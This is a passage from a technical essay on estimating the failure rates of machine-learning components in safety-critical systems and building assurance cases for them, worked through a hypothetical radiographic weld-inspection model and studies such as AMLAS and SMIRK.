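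Much of Butler and Finelli's paper concerns redundancy. Engineers can have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide each output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the versions fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But independence is a claim about very rare events. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, any given pair fails together about once in ten billion hours. If the pair actually fails together once in ten million hours, testers could run both versions for 100 years and probably never see it. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can refute independence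 but cannot establish it for systems that must be extremely reliable.

Both papers make assumptions that mostly favour the system. They assume realistic test conditions and a constant failure rate, and their calculations also assume that testers notice every failure. Without these assumptions, the tests would have to be even longer. Butler and Finelli allow one exception, a system that seldom receives an input and can be tested very quickly. If it receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing takes 16 days instead of the 1.14 million years they calculate for a fast control system. They set this case aside because real-time control systems usually handle many inputs a second.

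Faster computers have since made long simulated tests more practical. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their argument 20 years on, but point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the oracle and the test equipment are completely trustworthy. Faster computers do little for the weld site, because it has too few defective welds.

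### Components with modest targets

The 1993 arguments leave room for testing when the target is less strict. Butler and Finelli reserve the term "ultrareliability" for failure rates below one in ten million hours. Littlewood and Strigini say in their review that the lowest probability of failure on demand that can be claimed depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as 0.0001, though some readers have credited them with one. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) repeat that statistics alone cannot give sufficient assurance before use, but they are writing about systems with very stringent requirements, including some in aviation, nuclear power and self-driving vehicles.

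Many AI components need much less, because the people and equipment around them can catch their failures. Littlewood and Strigini proposed this kind of design in 1993 as one remedy. They cite a British nuclear guideline of the time that did not allow anyone to assume a pfd better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate protection. A pfd of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable for the reactor Littlewood and Wright describe because the reactor had other defences, notably a simple backup system without software. A modest target may also be enough when people doing the same job often fail. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of surgery, where a moderately dependable robot could reduce the existing risk.

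Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that developers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. Standards are unlikely to require it because it will not always be practical. Ashmore warns that developers who only follow a standard may therefore miss opportunities to reduce risk, which matters where the law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable.

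The weld model's limit of one miss in 300 defects is less strict than the aircraft limit only because an inspector also reads every film. The site must show that the inspector misses no more than 30% of the defects that the model misses. Showing this at 95% confidence would require the inspector to catch nine out of nine such defects, since 0.7⁹ is about 0.04. A model that misses one defect in 300 would take about 2,700 defective welds to produce nine misses. Testing the model and inspector together against the overall limit of 0.001 would take 2,995, so dividing the target between them saves little testing. If the site could assume that the model's and inspector's misses were independent, 149 defective welds would be enough for the model and 59 for the inspector, and the same welds could be used for both. Butler and Finelli's objection to redundant software also applies to this assumption.

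The site could reduce the number of welds needed by collecting defects that the model missed during development and mixing their films into the inspector's ordinary work. It would then need only nine such defects, provided that the inspector caught them all. This works only if the collected defects are as hard for the inspector to see as those that the finished model will miss. If later training enables the model to find the easier ones, the defects it still misses may also be harder for the inspector, and the test would overestimate how many the inspector will catch in practice.

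## Estimating the reliability of a machine-learning component

Suppose the weld model is tested on 898 films of known defects and misses none. This result is evidence about next year's welds only if the site knows the operational profile, the test films are independent samples from it, the test oracle is trustworthy, and the site uses the same model it tested. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) similarly relies on demand frequencies, an accurate oracle and independent trials to estimate the probability of failure on demand (pfd). It adds that an assessor must specify both the intended use and what counts as a failure, because users differ in both.

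### Four conditions for a valid estimate

The operational profile of a model that reads images is a distribution over all possible images, which nobody can write down, so in practice the site records a few features, such as pipe thickness, film density and type of defect. The mix of test films may also differ from the mix in use. Dong and colleagues note that developers normally collect balanced training data so that the model does well on every category, and test films often come from the same collection. Adelard points out that splitting one collection into training and test sets can show that the model fits the data, but any gap in the collection will be in both sets. The site can look for a mismatch by comparing the recorded features of the test films with those of films in use, but this won't reveal a change in a feature that nobody records.

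Successive frames from a camera are almost identical, so independence is a problem for any component that reads a stream of images. For object detection, Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears. Test films can also share an irrelevant clue with the training films. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that learns to recognise the hospital's name on a radiograph because most of the positive cases came from there. A weld model could do the same with a marker that one workshop puts on its films. It would then pass a test on that workshop's films but do worse on films from elsewhere, or on the same films with the marker covered. Misses that cluster in one batch of welds are another warning sign.

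The oracle for the weld films is usually a human label, and even a few wrong labels matter when the target is strict. If the inspectors mislabelled one test film in 100, there would be three wrong labels for every permitted miss. Adelard expects people to label or review each test case in most applications, which is impractical on a large scale. The site can estimate its labelling error rate by having two inspectors label the same films separately and by cutting open a sample of the welds.

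Finally, a test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Adelard warns that even the order of the training data can significantly affect the result of training. The test result may also no longer apply after changes outside the model, such as a new film scanner or a different threshold for raising a flag. The site can check for accidental changes by periodically rescanning a fixed set of films and comparing the outputs with the original ones.

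### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs met in use and those on which the model was trained or tested. In its milder form, familiar inputs occur in new proportions, as they did when the site changed its welding process. Suppose that the site sorts its defective welds into three groups, or cells, according to how the defect looks on film:

| Cell | Miss probability | Frequency before | Contribution before | Frequency after | Contribution after |
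|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear defect | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 | 0.86 | 0.00086 |
| Faint defect | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0.0009 |
| Defect partly hidden by the weld's edge | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.0038 | | 0.0118 |

The pfd, again calculated as a weighted sum, roughly triples after the shift, from slightly above the site's limit of 0.0033 to about three and a half times that limit. The partly hidden defects account for just over half of the pfd before the shift and 85% afterwards.

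A shift of this size would probably be noticeable. If the profile had not changed, about one of the site's 100 defects a year would be partly hidden, and the chance of seeing five or more such defects in a year would be about 0.3%. A smaller shift is harder to detect, because three or more would turn up by chance in about one year in 12.

The rare cell is also the hardest to measure. If the supplier makes 30 specimens with partly hidden defects and the model misses six, the best estimate of the miss probability is 0.2, but the 95% upper bound is about 0.36. Using that bound would raise the total from 0.0038 to 0.0054, even if every other figure in the table were exact. It therefore makes sense to test rare, difficult cells more heavily than their frequency suggests and then weight the results by the real frequencies. Dong and colleagues cite two methods, by Li and colleagues and by Guerriero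 and colleagues, that sample test inputs unevenly to reduce the cost of testing.

The frequencies are uncertain too. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which concerns groups of cooperating language models, groups demands of similar difficulty into subdomains and estimates the profile from a usage log. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, in which the assessor fixes only the total weight s of prior opinion and leaves open how that weight is divided among the subdomains. If m of the M logged demands fall in a subdomain, its estimated frequency lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s). For the weld site, take s = 2 and a log of 100 defects, divided 90, 9 and 1. The pfd is then 0.0037 if all the prior weight is on the best subdomain and 0.0076 if it is all on the worst. A log of 1,000 defects in the same proportions narrows the range to between 0.0038 and 0.0042. A longer log helps only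 if future demands resemble those in the period it covers.

Unfamiliar inputs cause a worse problem, which adjusting the weights cannot fix. If the site starts to weld a new alloy, films of those welds may belong to none of the three cells, so no miss probability exists for them. Adelard lists causes of drift that range from major changes in how a plant runs to the slow degradation of a sensor. It also notes that developers may get better accuracy now from training data focused on current conditions, but that more varied data may make the model less sensitive to later changes.

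*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025) gives frost and dimmer light as examples of changes that can degrade a component's performance and lead to accidents. In its approach, which extends an existing assurance process called AMLAS, developers argue before deployment that such changes will leave performance "reasonably unaffected". Reliability here means that performance stays steady when conditions change, so a component could be reliable in this sense and still have a high probability of failure on demand (pfd).

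### The cell-based model

Dong and colleagues turn the same weighted sum into a general reliability assessment model for classifiers. Their cells are far smaller than the three above, and a computer generates most of the test inputs. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into cells so small that every input in a cell has the same correct label. This relies on an observation about real image collections, that images with different correct labels are at least some distance 2r apart. The distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. The analyst estimates r from the data and chooses a smaller cell radius.
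2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation places a smooth hump at each recorded input and adds the humps together. The height of the curve at the centre of a cell, multiplied by the cell's volume, gives the cell's frequency, Opᵢ.
3. Estimate the probability λᵢ that the model misclassifies an input from cell i, by drawing random inputs from the cell and counting the wrong answers. If the cell contains recorded inputs, their label is taken as correct. If it is empty, the correct label is assumed to be the one that the model itself gives most often. If the recorded labels conflict, λᵢ is set to 1.
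4. Add up the products to get the overall probability of misclassification, λ = Σ Opᵢλᵢ. The variances of the separate estimates combine into a variance for λ, and the 97.5% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of that variance.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a problem from Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. They estimate r at 0.004013 and divide the square into 250 × 250 cells. The model misclassifies 1.8% of the ordinary test points. The average of λᵢ over all cells is 0.0030, and weighting by frequency raises it to 0.0049 because many inputs fall near the boundary between the classes, where mistakes are common. The published upper bound is 0.004899, barely above the estimate. This bound matches their formula only if 0.000004, which they list as the variance, is actually the standard deviation. If it is the variance,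 the bound should be nearly 0.009.

The full method is impossible for images because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Instead, Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers with a neural network, estimate the frequencies in the compressed space, test small regions around a random sample of images, and take a weighted average of the results.

Within a region, misclassifications may be too rare to find by simple sampling, but adaptive multilevel splitting, a method for simulating rare events, can estimate their probability. It first finds inputs that are somewhat closer to being misclassified, then searches near those for inputs that are closer still, repeating this until it reaches misclassified inputs. Multiplying the probabilities of passing each stage gives the probability of misclassification. If one sample in ten passes each stage, six stages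 reach an event with a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 samples at each stage, this takes about 6,000 samples, whereas simple sampling would need millions to find more than a few cases.

### What the studies found

Dong and colleagues tried the method on two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). For each, they compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model.

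| Collection and training | Error on test images | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0235 | 0.00047 |
| MNIST, adversarial | 0.0212 | 0.00018 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 0.1628 | 0.0968 |

The two measures rank the CIFAR-10 models in opposite orders. The ordinary model makes about half as many errors on the test images, but its estimated λ is more than three times as high. The estimate includes artificial variations around each image, and the ordinary model performs badly on them. Which model would fail less often in use depends on whether real images vary in that way.

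On MNIST, the ordinary model gets one test image in 43 wrong, but its estimated error rate is one in 2,100, about 50 times lower. A regulator would want to know why the component should be credited with the lower rate. Dong and colleagues attribute the low MNIST estimates to a very uneven profile. The regions also seem to include training images, since the estimate uses 70,000 regions and MNIST has only 10,000 test images.

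The underwater study used a simulated vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The researchers compressed each image from 196,608 pixel values to eight numbers. Adversarial training lowered the estimated failure probability but also lowered the detector's average precision on test images (a score from 0 to 1) from 0.92 to 0.85. The ground-vehicle study used a real robot that recognised five traffic signs. There, adversarial training cut average precision from 0.99 to 0.80, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues conclude that such a large loss of accuracy can make a model less reliable overall.

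The method's result for CORONET, a tool that helps doctors decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, agreed with a simple count over 100,000 random samples. This agreement supports the calculation but does not show that the assumed inputs match real patients.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes that the recorded data represent the operational profile, that inputs are spread evenly within each cell, and that errors in the separate estimates are independent. They admit that independence is hard to justify, and it cannot hold exactly for the frequencies, which must add up to one. Still, the researchers doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions. The vehicle studies cover only classifying objects, not locating or tracking them.

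For the weld model, the most worrying assumption is that the model's majority answer is correct in empty cells. Suppose that no recorded film shows a partly hidden defect, and that the model actually misses 80% of them. The method would then treat "clear" as the correct answer and count only the 20% of defects the model catches as errors. It would report a pfd of 0.0038 when the true figure was 0.0098. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails where the model does worse than random guessing, and suggest paying people to label inputs there, but the site would first have to find those inputs.

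The first step may also fail for welds. A faint lack of fusion might change the film by only a few shades of grey, so the cells would have to be extremely small. If competent inspectors disagree about a mark, there may be no distance that reliably separates a defective film from a sound one.

### Can testing show enough?

Adelard considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software, whether reliability is measured per demand or per year. Testers of conventional software concentrate on the boundary values at which the program's behaviour changes, because they can predict what happens between them. With a trained model, testers may be unable to identify the boundaries, and errors can occur far from any boundary they expected. Engineers also cannot trace the model's behaviour to its design, so they depend largely on black-box tests, which can cover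 only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

This is a strong argument against claiming that a model is correct on every input, or on nearly every kind of input, but a weaker one against a claim about a failure rate. A random sample does not need to cover the input space, and nobody has to predict the outputs between the test points. The formula for the number of tests does not include the number of possible images, although Dong and colleagues suggest that ordinary statistical testing needs a large sample because that number is vast. If the four conditions hold, 898 films without a miss are enough for a limit of one in 300, however many different films could exist.

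Adelard's doubts about labels and representative data apply to failure rates, and they matter more as the target gets stricter. Showing a pfd below 0.0001 would take almost 30,000 defective welds, or 300 years' supply at the site, and a handful of wrong labels could spoil the result. Simulation does not remove this difficulty. Dong and colleagues estimated a misclassification probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ in one MNIST region, but that figure describes evenly distributed artificial variations around a single digit, and no test on real images could confirm it. Adelard's conclusion therefore seems right for the low failure rates expected of important safety software, but it does not rule out claiming a measured failure rate of one in ten, or perhaps one in 300, for a narrow task with well-checked data.

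### The model's own confidence scores

Many models attach a confidence score to each output, but Adelard warns against treating this score as a probability because little evidence links it to the chance of a correct answer. According to Adelard, developers may train the model to output the score, calculate it from the strength of the output signal, or measure how stable the output is when the input changes slightly.

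The stability score resembles the third step of the cell-based model, which also tests small variations of an input, but Dong and colleagues compare the model's predictions with the correct label. They give the example of a classifier that labels every image "dog", which is perfectly stable but useless. In an empty cell, however, the label comes from the model's own predictions, so their estimate measures little more than stability.

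The supplier can test whether the model's scores match its accuracy on labelled films. If the model gives 1,000 films a score of 99% but is correct on only 970 of them, the score is too high. But this test depends on the same four conditions as any other, and a score that is accurate for one mix of films may be wrong for another. It is safer to use the scores to send low-scoring films to a second inspector. The site would then test the model and the inspector together, including on films that the model gets wrong despite a high score, and would not need to treat the score as a probability.

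## Building an assurance case for a machine-learning component

If the weld model misses none of 898 defects in a valid test, the supplier has supported one claim, about its miss rate. The regulator will also ask why one in 300 is a suitable limit, where the films came from, how the inspector uses the model's output and what will happen when the welds change. In an assurance case, the site answers these questions and shows how each answer bears on safety. A case has five kinds of part:

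- A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the model misses no more than one significant defect in 300".
- Evidence is a record that establishes facts, such as a test report.
- An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a larger claim.
- Context is what a reader needs in order to interpret a claim, such as the list of welds it covers.
- An assumption is a statement that the case relies on but does not support.

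### Two notations

Engineers usually draw a case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has one symbol for each of the three parts in its name. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a claim is a goal, a piece of evidence is a solution, and a strategy explains how the engineers have broken a goal into smaller ones. GSN also has symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. The claim about the weld model's miss rate looks like this in both:

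| Content | In CAE | In GSN |
|---|---|---|
| The model misses no more than one significant defect in 300. | Claim | Goal |
| The site's requirements define "significant" and list the welds. | Wording of the claim, or a note | Context |
| A random sample of 898 defects without a miss shows this with 95% confidence. | Argument | Strategy, with a justification |
| The test films are a random sample of the defects that the model will meet. | Side-claim | Assumption, or a further goal |
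| The model missed none of the 898 defects. | Sub-claim | Goal |
| Test report | Evidence | Solution |

The random-sampling condition is the weakest part of this argument. If the supplier draws it as an assumption in GSN, the branch stops there without any evidence. In CAE, engineers can attach it as a side-claim, which needs support like any other claim. They can get the same result in GSN by writing the condition as a goal, so the notation matters less than how engineers use it.

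### AMLAS, stage by stage

Engineers who use a notation must still decide which claims to make. The most detailed guidance for machine learning comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage process that runs alongside development. At the end of each stage, developers complete a GSN argument pattern with their own evidence. The method is mainly for supervised learning that finishes before the component goes into use, as in the weld example.

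| Stage | Main products | Claim that they support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component; descriptions of the system and its surroundings | The component meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the model; results of a check on their validity | The measurable requirements preserve the intent of the safety requirements, and the model meets them |
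| 3. Data | Data requirements; three data sets; a log of how the team produced them; validation results | The data are good enough for developing and verifying the model |
| 4. Model learning | The model; a development log; internal test results | The developers built the model in a suitable way |
| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | The model meets each requirement on data that its developers have not seen |
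| 6. Deployment | A log of expected errors; results of integration tests | The component meets its safety requirements inside the system and will go on doing so |

In the scoping stage, engineers define what the component must achieve without mentioning machine learning. They take account of backup equipment and human checks, including the effect of automation bias. At the weld site, the engineers use this stage to divide the limit of 0.001 between the model and the inspector. The AMLAS argument assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, so the site has to justify them in the safety case for the whole inspection system.

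The second stage turns each safety requirement into something a tester can measure. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must identify pedestrians at a crossing. The model's requirements might be to detect people in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and to place them within five pixels of their true position. The requirements must also cover robustness, meaning good performance on inputs that differ somewhat from the training data. For welds, that could mean meeting the limit of one in 300 across a stated range of film densities. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that meets them and see whether it behaves safely. Translating safety requirements in this way is difficult, and Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) warn in their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, that traditional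 approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

Data requirements specify that the films should be relevant (made with the kinds of source and film that the site uses), complete (covering the range of conditions), accurate (correctly labelled) and balanced (with a suitable mix of cases). Completeness can be impossible to achieve even for a simple task. Hawkins and colleagues describe a model that identifies 43 types of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, which makes 16,856 combinations. Developers have to find the gaps in their data and explain why they are acceptable. Labelling also needs care. In one study of retinal images that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same model made 30% fewer errors when specialists settled the labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

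The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train and tune the model on the first and test candidate models on the second. The third is for verification. The people who collect it look for realistic ways to make the model fail, and they do not share the data with the developers. The verification set cannot also serve as the statistical test of 898 films, because it deliberately contains a larger share of difficult cases than real use does. The weld supplier would need one set for finding failures and another, drawn at random, for measuring how often they occur. This would be difficult with so few defective welds, because a film used in one set would not be available for the other.

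During model learning, the developers record why they chose a type of model, how they set its parameters and how they picked the final version. Each requirement then needs at least one verification activity, usually testing, although engineers can sometimes prove a property mathematically. Hawkins and colleagues caution that such proofs may be hard to relate to real conditions. For example, a proof that the output stays the same when each pixel changes by less than 0.06 does little to show how the model will perform in rain.

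In the last stage, engineers list the errors they expect from the model, design the system to tolerate them, and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. They may first run the new system in the background while the existing one stays in control. The final claim, that the component will remain safe during operation, needs evidence from actual use. Hawkins and colleagues refer readers to other guidance for that evidence.

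Some components learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS for these components, using the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and spend little time in unsafe zones.

### AMLAS applied to emergency braking

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete AMLAS case for SMIRK, an automatic braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. They believe it was the first full use of AMLAS by people other than its creators. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a model checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A runtime monitor rejects detections that do not resemble the training images, so that the car does not brake for a traffic cone. Although SMIRK's operating domain is limited to rural roads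 in good conditions, the case needed all 34 items of evidence that AMLAS prescribes.

The monitor's effect on the verification data shows why engineers have to read such evidence closely:

| Measure | Limit | Model alone | Model with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

The model alone raised too many false alarms. Adding the monitor solved that problem but increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Both results were within the limits, so SMIRK passed verification on all its requirements. The internal tests had given little warning of the increase, because the monitor added only 20 misses in those tests. In the verification data, over 90% of the extra misses across all distances were of men. With the monitor, SMIRK missed 3.8% of the men and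 0.13% of the women. A limit on the overall miss rate can hide a difference of this size, just as it could hide a high miss rate for lack of fusion at the weld site.

Borg and colleagues then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians. The system began braking at the first possible moment in every scenario, but still hit the pedestrian in two. In the worse collision, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and braking barely slowed the car before the impact. The model had met its requirements in both collisions. The safety case for the whole vehicle has to address whether such collisions are tolerable.

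Several parts of the work proved hard:

- Nothing appears in a simulator unless someone puts it there, so the images without pedestrians had very little variety. This weakens the evidence on false alarms.
- The monitor could not reliably tell cylinders from people at close range. The team switched it off for objects nearer than ten metres and recorded the weakness in the error log.
- The measures confused newcomers. If the model finds a child but draws an inaccurate box around the child, the standard method counts a false detection, although braking would be correct.
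- Companies in the project were reluctant to attach their names to a safety case for fear of liability. The team largely removed the records of who had contributed what, and acknowledged that this weakened the study.

Borg and colleagues expect the data and deployment stages to change most for a real vehicle. Many of the 208,884 verification images are neighbouring frames rather than independent trials, so the paper's percentages are not statistical estimates of failure probability.

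### Arguments around the model

Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, place AMLAS inside a larger argument. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced argument weighs safety against other ethical concerns such as privacy and fairness, an integrated one connects the technical evidence to the social setting, and a grounded one keeps established practices such as hazard analysis. The full argument has four parts:

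- an ethics argument, on whether the people affected can accept the trade-offs
- a system safety argument, on hazards, backup equipment and human oversight
- an argument about any model trained for a specific purpose, for which AMLAS supplies the patterns
- an argument about any general-purpose model, based on evaluations, independent audits and attempts to make the model misbehave

The weld site would need the first three, and most of the work would be in the second and third. It would also need the fourth if the supplier built its film reader on a general-purpose model that handles text and images.

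*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on generative and agentic AI, systems that produce content or carry out tasks with some independence. Lee and colleagues argue that traditional safety cases fit these systems badly because developers discover what the systems can do only after training, testers often have no agreed correct answer to check the output against, and an outside supplier may update the underlying model without notice. They sort claims, arguments and evidence into types and combine them into reusable templates. They also give four patterns for common problems, including how to keep a case valid when the model changes and how to argue that a system is no riskier than the process it replaces when nobody can establish the right answer. Their worked example is a government system for evaluating tenders.

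The weld model has few of these problems, because it does not change in use and the site can cut a weld open to find the right answer. A comparative argument could still be useful if the site aims to be at least as safe as a single inspector. The BIG argument is more helpful for deciding which arguments a full case needs, and the templates are more helpful for drafting the individual steps.

### Assurance 2.0

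A case can contain every part that these frameworks call for and still reason badly. Bloomfield and Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a stricter form of CAE, to make each step easier to check. It allows only five kinds of step:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The model is reliable enough" becomes "its pfd is below one in 300".
- Decomposition divides a claim into parts. A claim about all significant defects becomes separate claims about pores, wormholes and lack of fusion.
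- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another, such as next year's films with the test films.
- Calculation derives one quantity from others, such as the site's overall miss rate from the figures for the model and the inspector.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to the document that directly supports it.

A step usually has a side-claim that states the condition it depends on. For example, dividing the defects into three types is valid only if no significant defect is of a fourth type, such as a crack. Together, the sub-claims and the side-claim should make the claim above them certain. If they only make it likely, the author has to label the step as inductive and examine it with extra care. The step from test films to future films is inductive because past welds can't guarantee what the next ones will be like.

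Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what evidence is from what it means. The measured claim might be that the model flagged all 898 defective welds in a test, and the useful claim is that its probability of failure on demand is below one in 300. A theory has to connect the two, and they complain that AI evaluation generally lacks such theories. Statistical sampling provides such a theory for failure rates when its conditions hold. In a separate position paper, they argue that testing is still not enough, because engineers need to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the required properties.

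The team building a case must also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. This counters the natural tendency to collect only favourable evidence. The team writes a small argument for each defeater, either refuting it or accepting it as a residual risk, which they must show to be negligible. A refuted defeater and its refutation may stay in the case as commentary.

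The case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. The test of 898 films would not meet this standard if the labels were at all doubtful. Someone might later find a defect in one of the tested welds that the model had missed and the labels had recorded as sound. The test would then have one miss and would no longer support the claim of one in 300. A supplier who had planned to allow one miss, and had found none in a test of 1,422 defects, could still make the claim after such a discovery. A longer test can therefore be worthwhile even after a shorter one has succeeded.

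### A fragment for the weld model

The top claim for the weld site is that the model is acceptably safe as an aid to the inspector, for the listed pipe welds at this site. A concretion step turns this into a limit: the model and the inspector together miss no more than one significant defect in 1,000, now and for as long as the site uses the model. A decomposition step then gives five sub-claims:

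| Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requirements: if the model misses no more than one defect in 300 and the inspector misses no more than 30% of those, the site meets its limit. | Hazard study, fault tree, review by welding and radiography specialists |
| Data: the films represent the site's welds and have correct labels. | Records of where the films came from, comparison with the site's mix of defects, second labelling, a sample of welds cut open |
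| Miss rate: the model's pfd is below one in 300, with 95% confidence. | Report of a test on 898 randomly chosen defects without a miss, run by people who did not develop the model |
| Inspector: the inspector misses no more than 30% of the defects that the model misses. | A trial in which inspectors caught nine out of nine such defects in ordinary work; a rule that they record a verdict before seeing the output |
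| Monitoring: the site will notice if the welds or the model's performance change, and will stop using the model if necessary. | Monitoring plan, named person with authority to stop, results of a practice run |

The decomposition needs a side-claim that a defect cannot escape in any other way. Since the fault tree allocated the whole limit to the two readers, the site must either show that other routes, such as a misfiled film, are negligible or reserve part of the limit for them.

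The calculation step also has a weakness, because combining two limits lowers the confidence in the result. If the model and the inspectors have each met a limit with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one test was misleading could be as high as 10%, so the combined limit has only 90% confidence. For 95% overall, the site could require 97.5% from each test. The model would then have to detect 1,105 defects without a miss, instead of 898, and the inspectors would have to catch 11 out of 11.

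A defeater for the third sub-claim concerns how the defects entered the test. If the supplier took them from past inspection records, every one is a defect that some inspector found. Defects that inspectors overlooked are absent, and the model may well do worse on those. Suppose that they make up 5% of all significant defects, and that the model misses 20% of them but only 0.1% of the rest. Its real pfd is

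(0.95 × 0.001) + (0.05 × 0.2) = 0.011,

which is more than three times the limit. The inspector is also unlikely to catch these defects, since other inspectors already failed to see them.

The supplier can answer by choosing test welds without relying on anyone's reading of a radiograph. Suppose other plants weld the same kinds of pipe and also scan every weld with ultrasound. The supplier draws 898 defects at random from the ultrasound records, in proportion to the site's mix of defect types, and gives the model the matching films. Inspectors had passed 43 of these welds, and the model flags all 43. That is too few to show much about overlooked defects alone, since the upper bound on the model's miss rate for them would be about 0.067. But the sub-claim covers the whole mix, and the sample now includes overlooked defects in their proper proportion. The case should still record as a residual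 risk any defect that neither ultrasound nor radiography reveals. Cutting open a random sample of welds would show whether such defects are common.

### Common faults

A common mistake is to write a claim that only restates the evidence. "The supplier tested the model on 898 films" is true if the test took place, whatever the result. "The model passed its test" gives the result but leaves the reader to work out what passing implies. The author should state that implication as a higher-level claim and explain how the test result supports it, because a wrong assumption is most likely to be in that reasoning.

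A probability of failure on demand applies only to a particular use, so the claim "The model misses fewer than one defect in 300" is incomplete without its context, an omission that is easy to overlook. The claim should specify the welds, the kinds of defect, the version of the model and the period it covers.

In their AMLAS patterns, Hawkins and colleagues rely on verification to show that a model meets its safety requirements. They state that data alone cannot guarantee this, and they use the arguments about data and training to increase confidence in the verification result. Some people writing assurance cases instead offer evidence about the development process as proof of how the model behaves. For example, a supplier might argue that its model is safe because the team completed all six stages of AMLAS.

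Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a measure of how strongly evidence supports a claim, which makes the difference visible. It is the logarithm of

P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false).

Suppose that the weld model is either good, missing one defect in 3,000, or poor, missing one in 100. The good model has a 74% chance of passing 898 tests without a miss and the poor one has a 0.012% chance, so a clean result is about 6,200 times as likely from the good model. Suppose also that 90% of good models and 60% of poor ones come from teams with complete development records. A good model is then only 1.5 times as likely as a poor one to have such records. A clean test on just 29 films is slightly weaker evidence than the records, because it is only 1.3 times as likely from the good model.

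Process evidence matters much more when it concerns the test itself. If the developers had trained the model on the 898 test films, even a poor model would probably pass, the ratio would fall to about one, and the clean result would be almost no evidence of a low miss rate. A log showing that they never had access to those films is therefore essential to the claim about the miss rate, even though it doesn't show how the model reads a weld.

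## What explanations of the model's outputs add as evidence

A supplier may also offer the regulator explanations of the weld model's outputs. The most familiar kind is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours the parts of a film that supposedly mattered most to the model's answer. If the colour lies over a pore, the flag looks well founded. How much an explanation adds to the case depends on what the supplier means by the word, which people use for different things.

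### Three meanings of "explanation"

- A local explanation gives the reasons for one output, such as why the model flagged this film. It can help an inspector check that output, or help an investigator work out why the model missed a particular defect.
- A global explanation describes how the model works in general. It can help developers find a weakness that affects many films and predict where the model will do badly.
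- A safety argument explains to a regulator why the whole system is safe enough. This is the job of the assurance case, which may cite local and global explanations as evidence.

Explanations do not measure how often the model fails. To count misses, the supplier needs only the model's outputs on films with known defects.

A few models are simple enough for a person to follow their working directly. For the rest, developers apply a separate explanation technique afterwards, which usually only approximates what the model does. In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) compared both kinds of model for predicting when a patient can come off a ventilator. A neural network scored 0.923 and logistic regression, a much simpler method, scored 0.827, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. They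 chose the network and explained it afterwards.

Jia and colleagues also set out where explanations belong in a safety case. During training, developers can trace a wrong output to the training examples that influenced it most, which may expose wrong labels. During validation, clinicians can check whether the model relies on medically sensible factors. But explanations do not help show that the software is correctly built and gives repeatable results, and performance must be measured separately. Jia and colleagues conclude that explanations are valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety".

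### An argument that a model is interpretable enough

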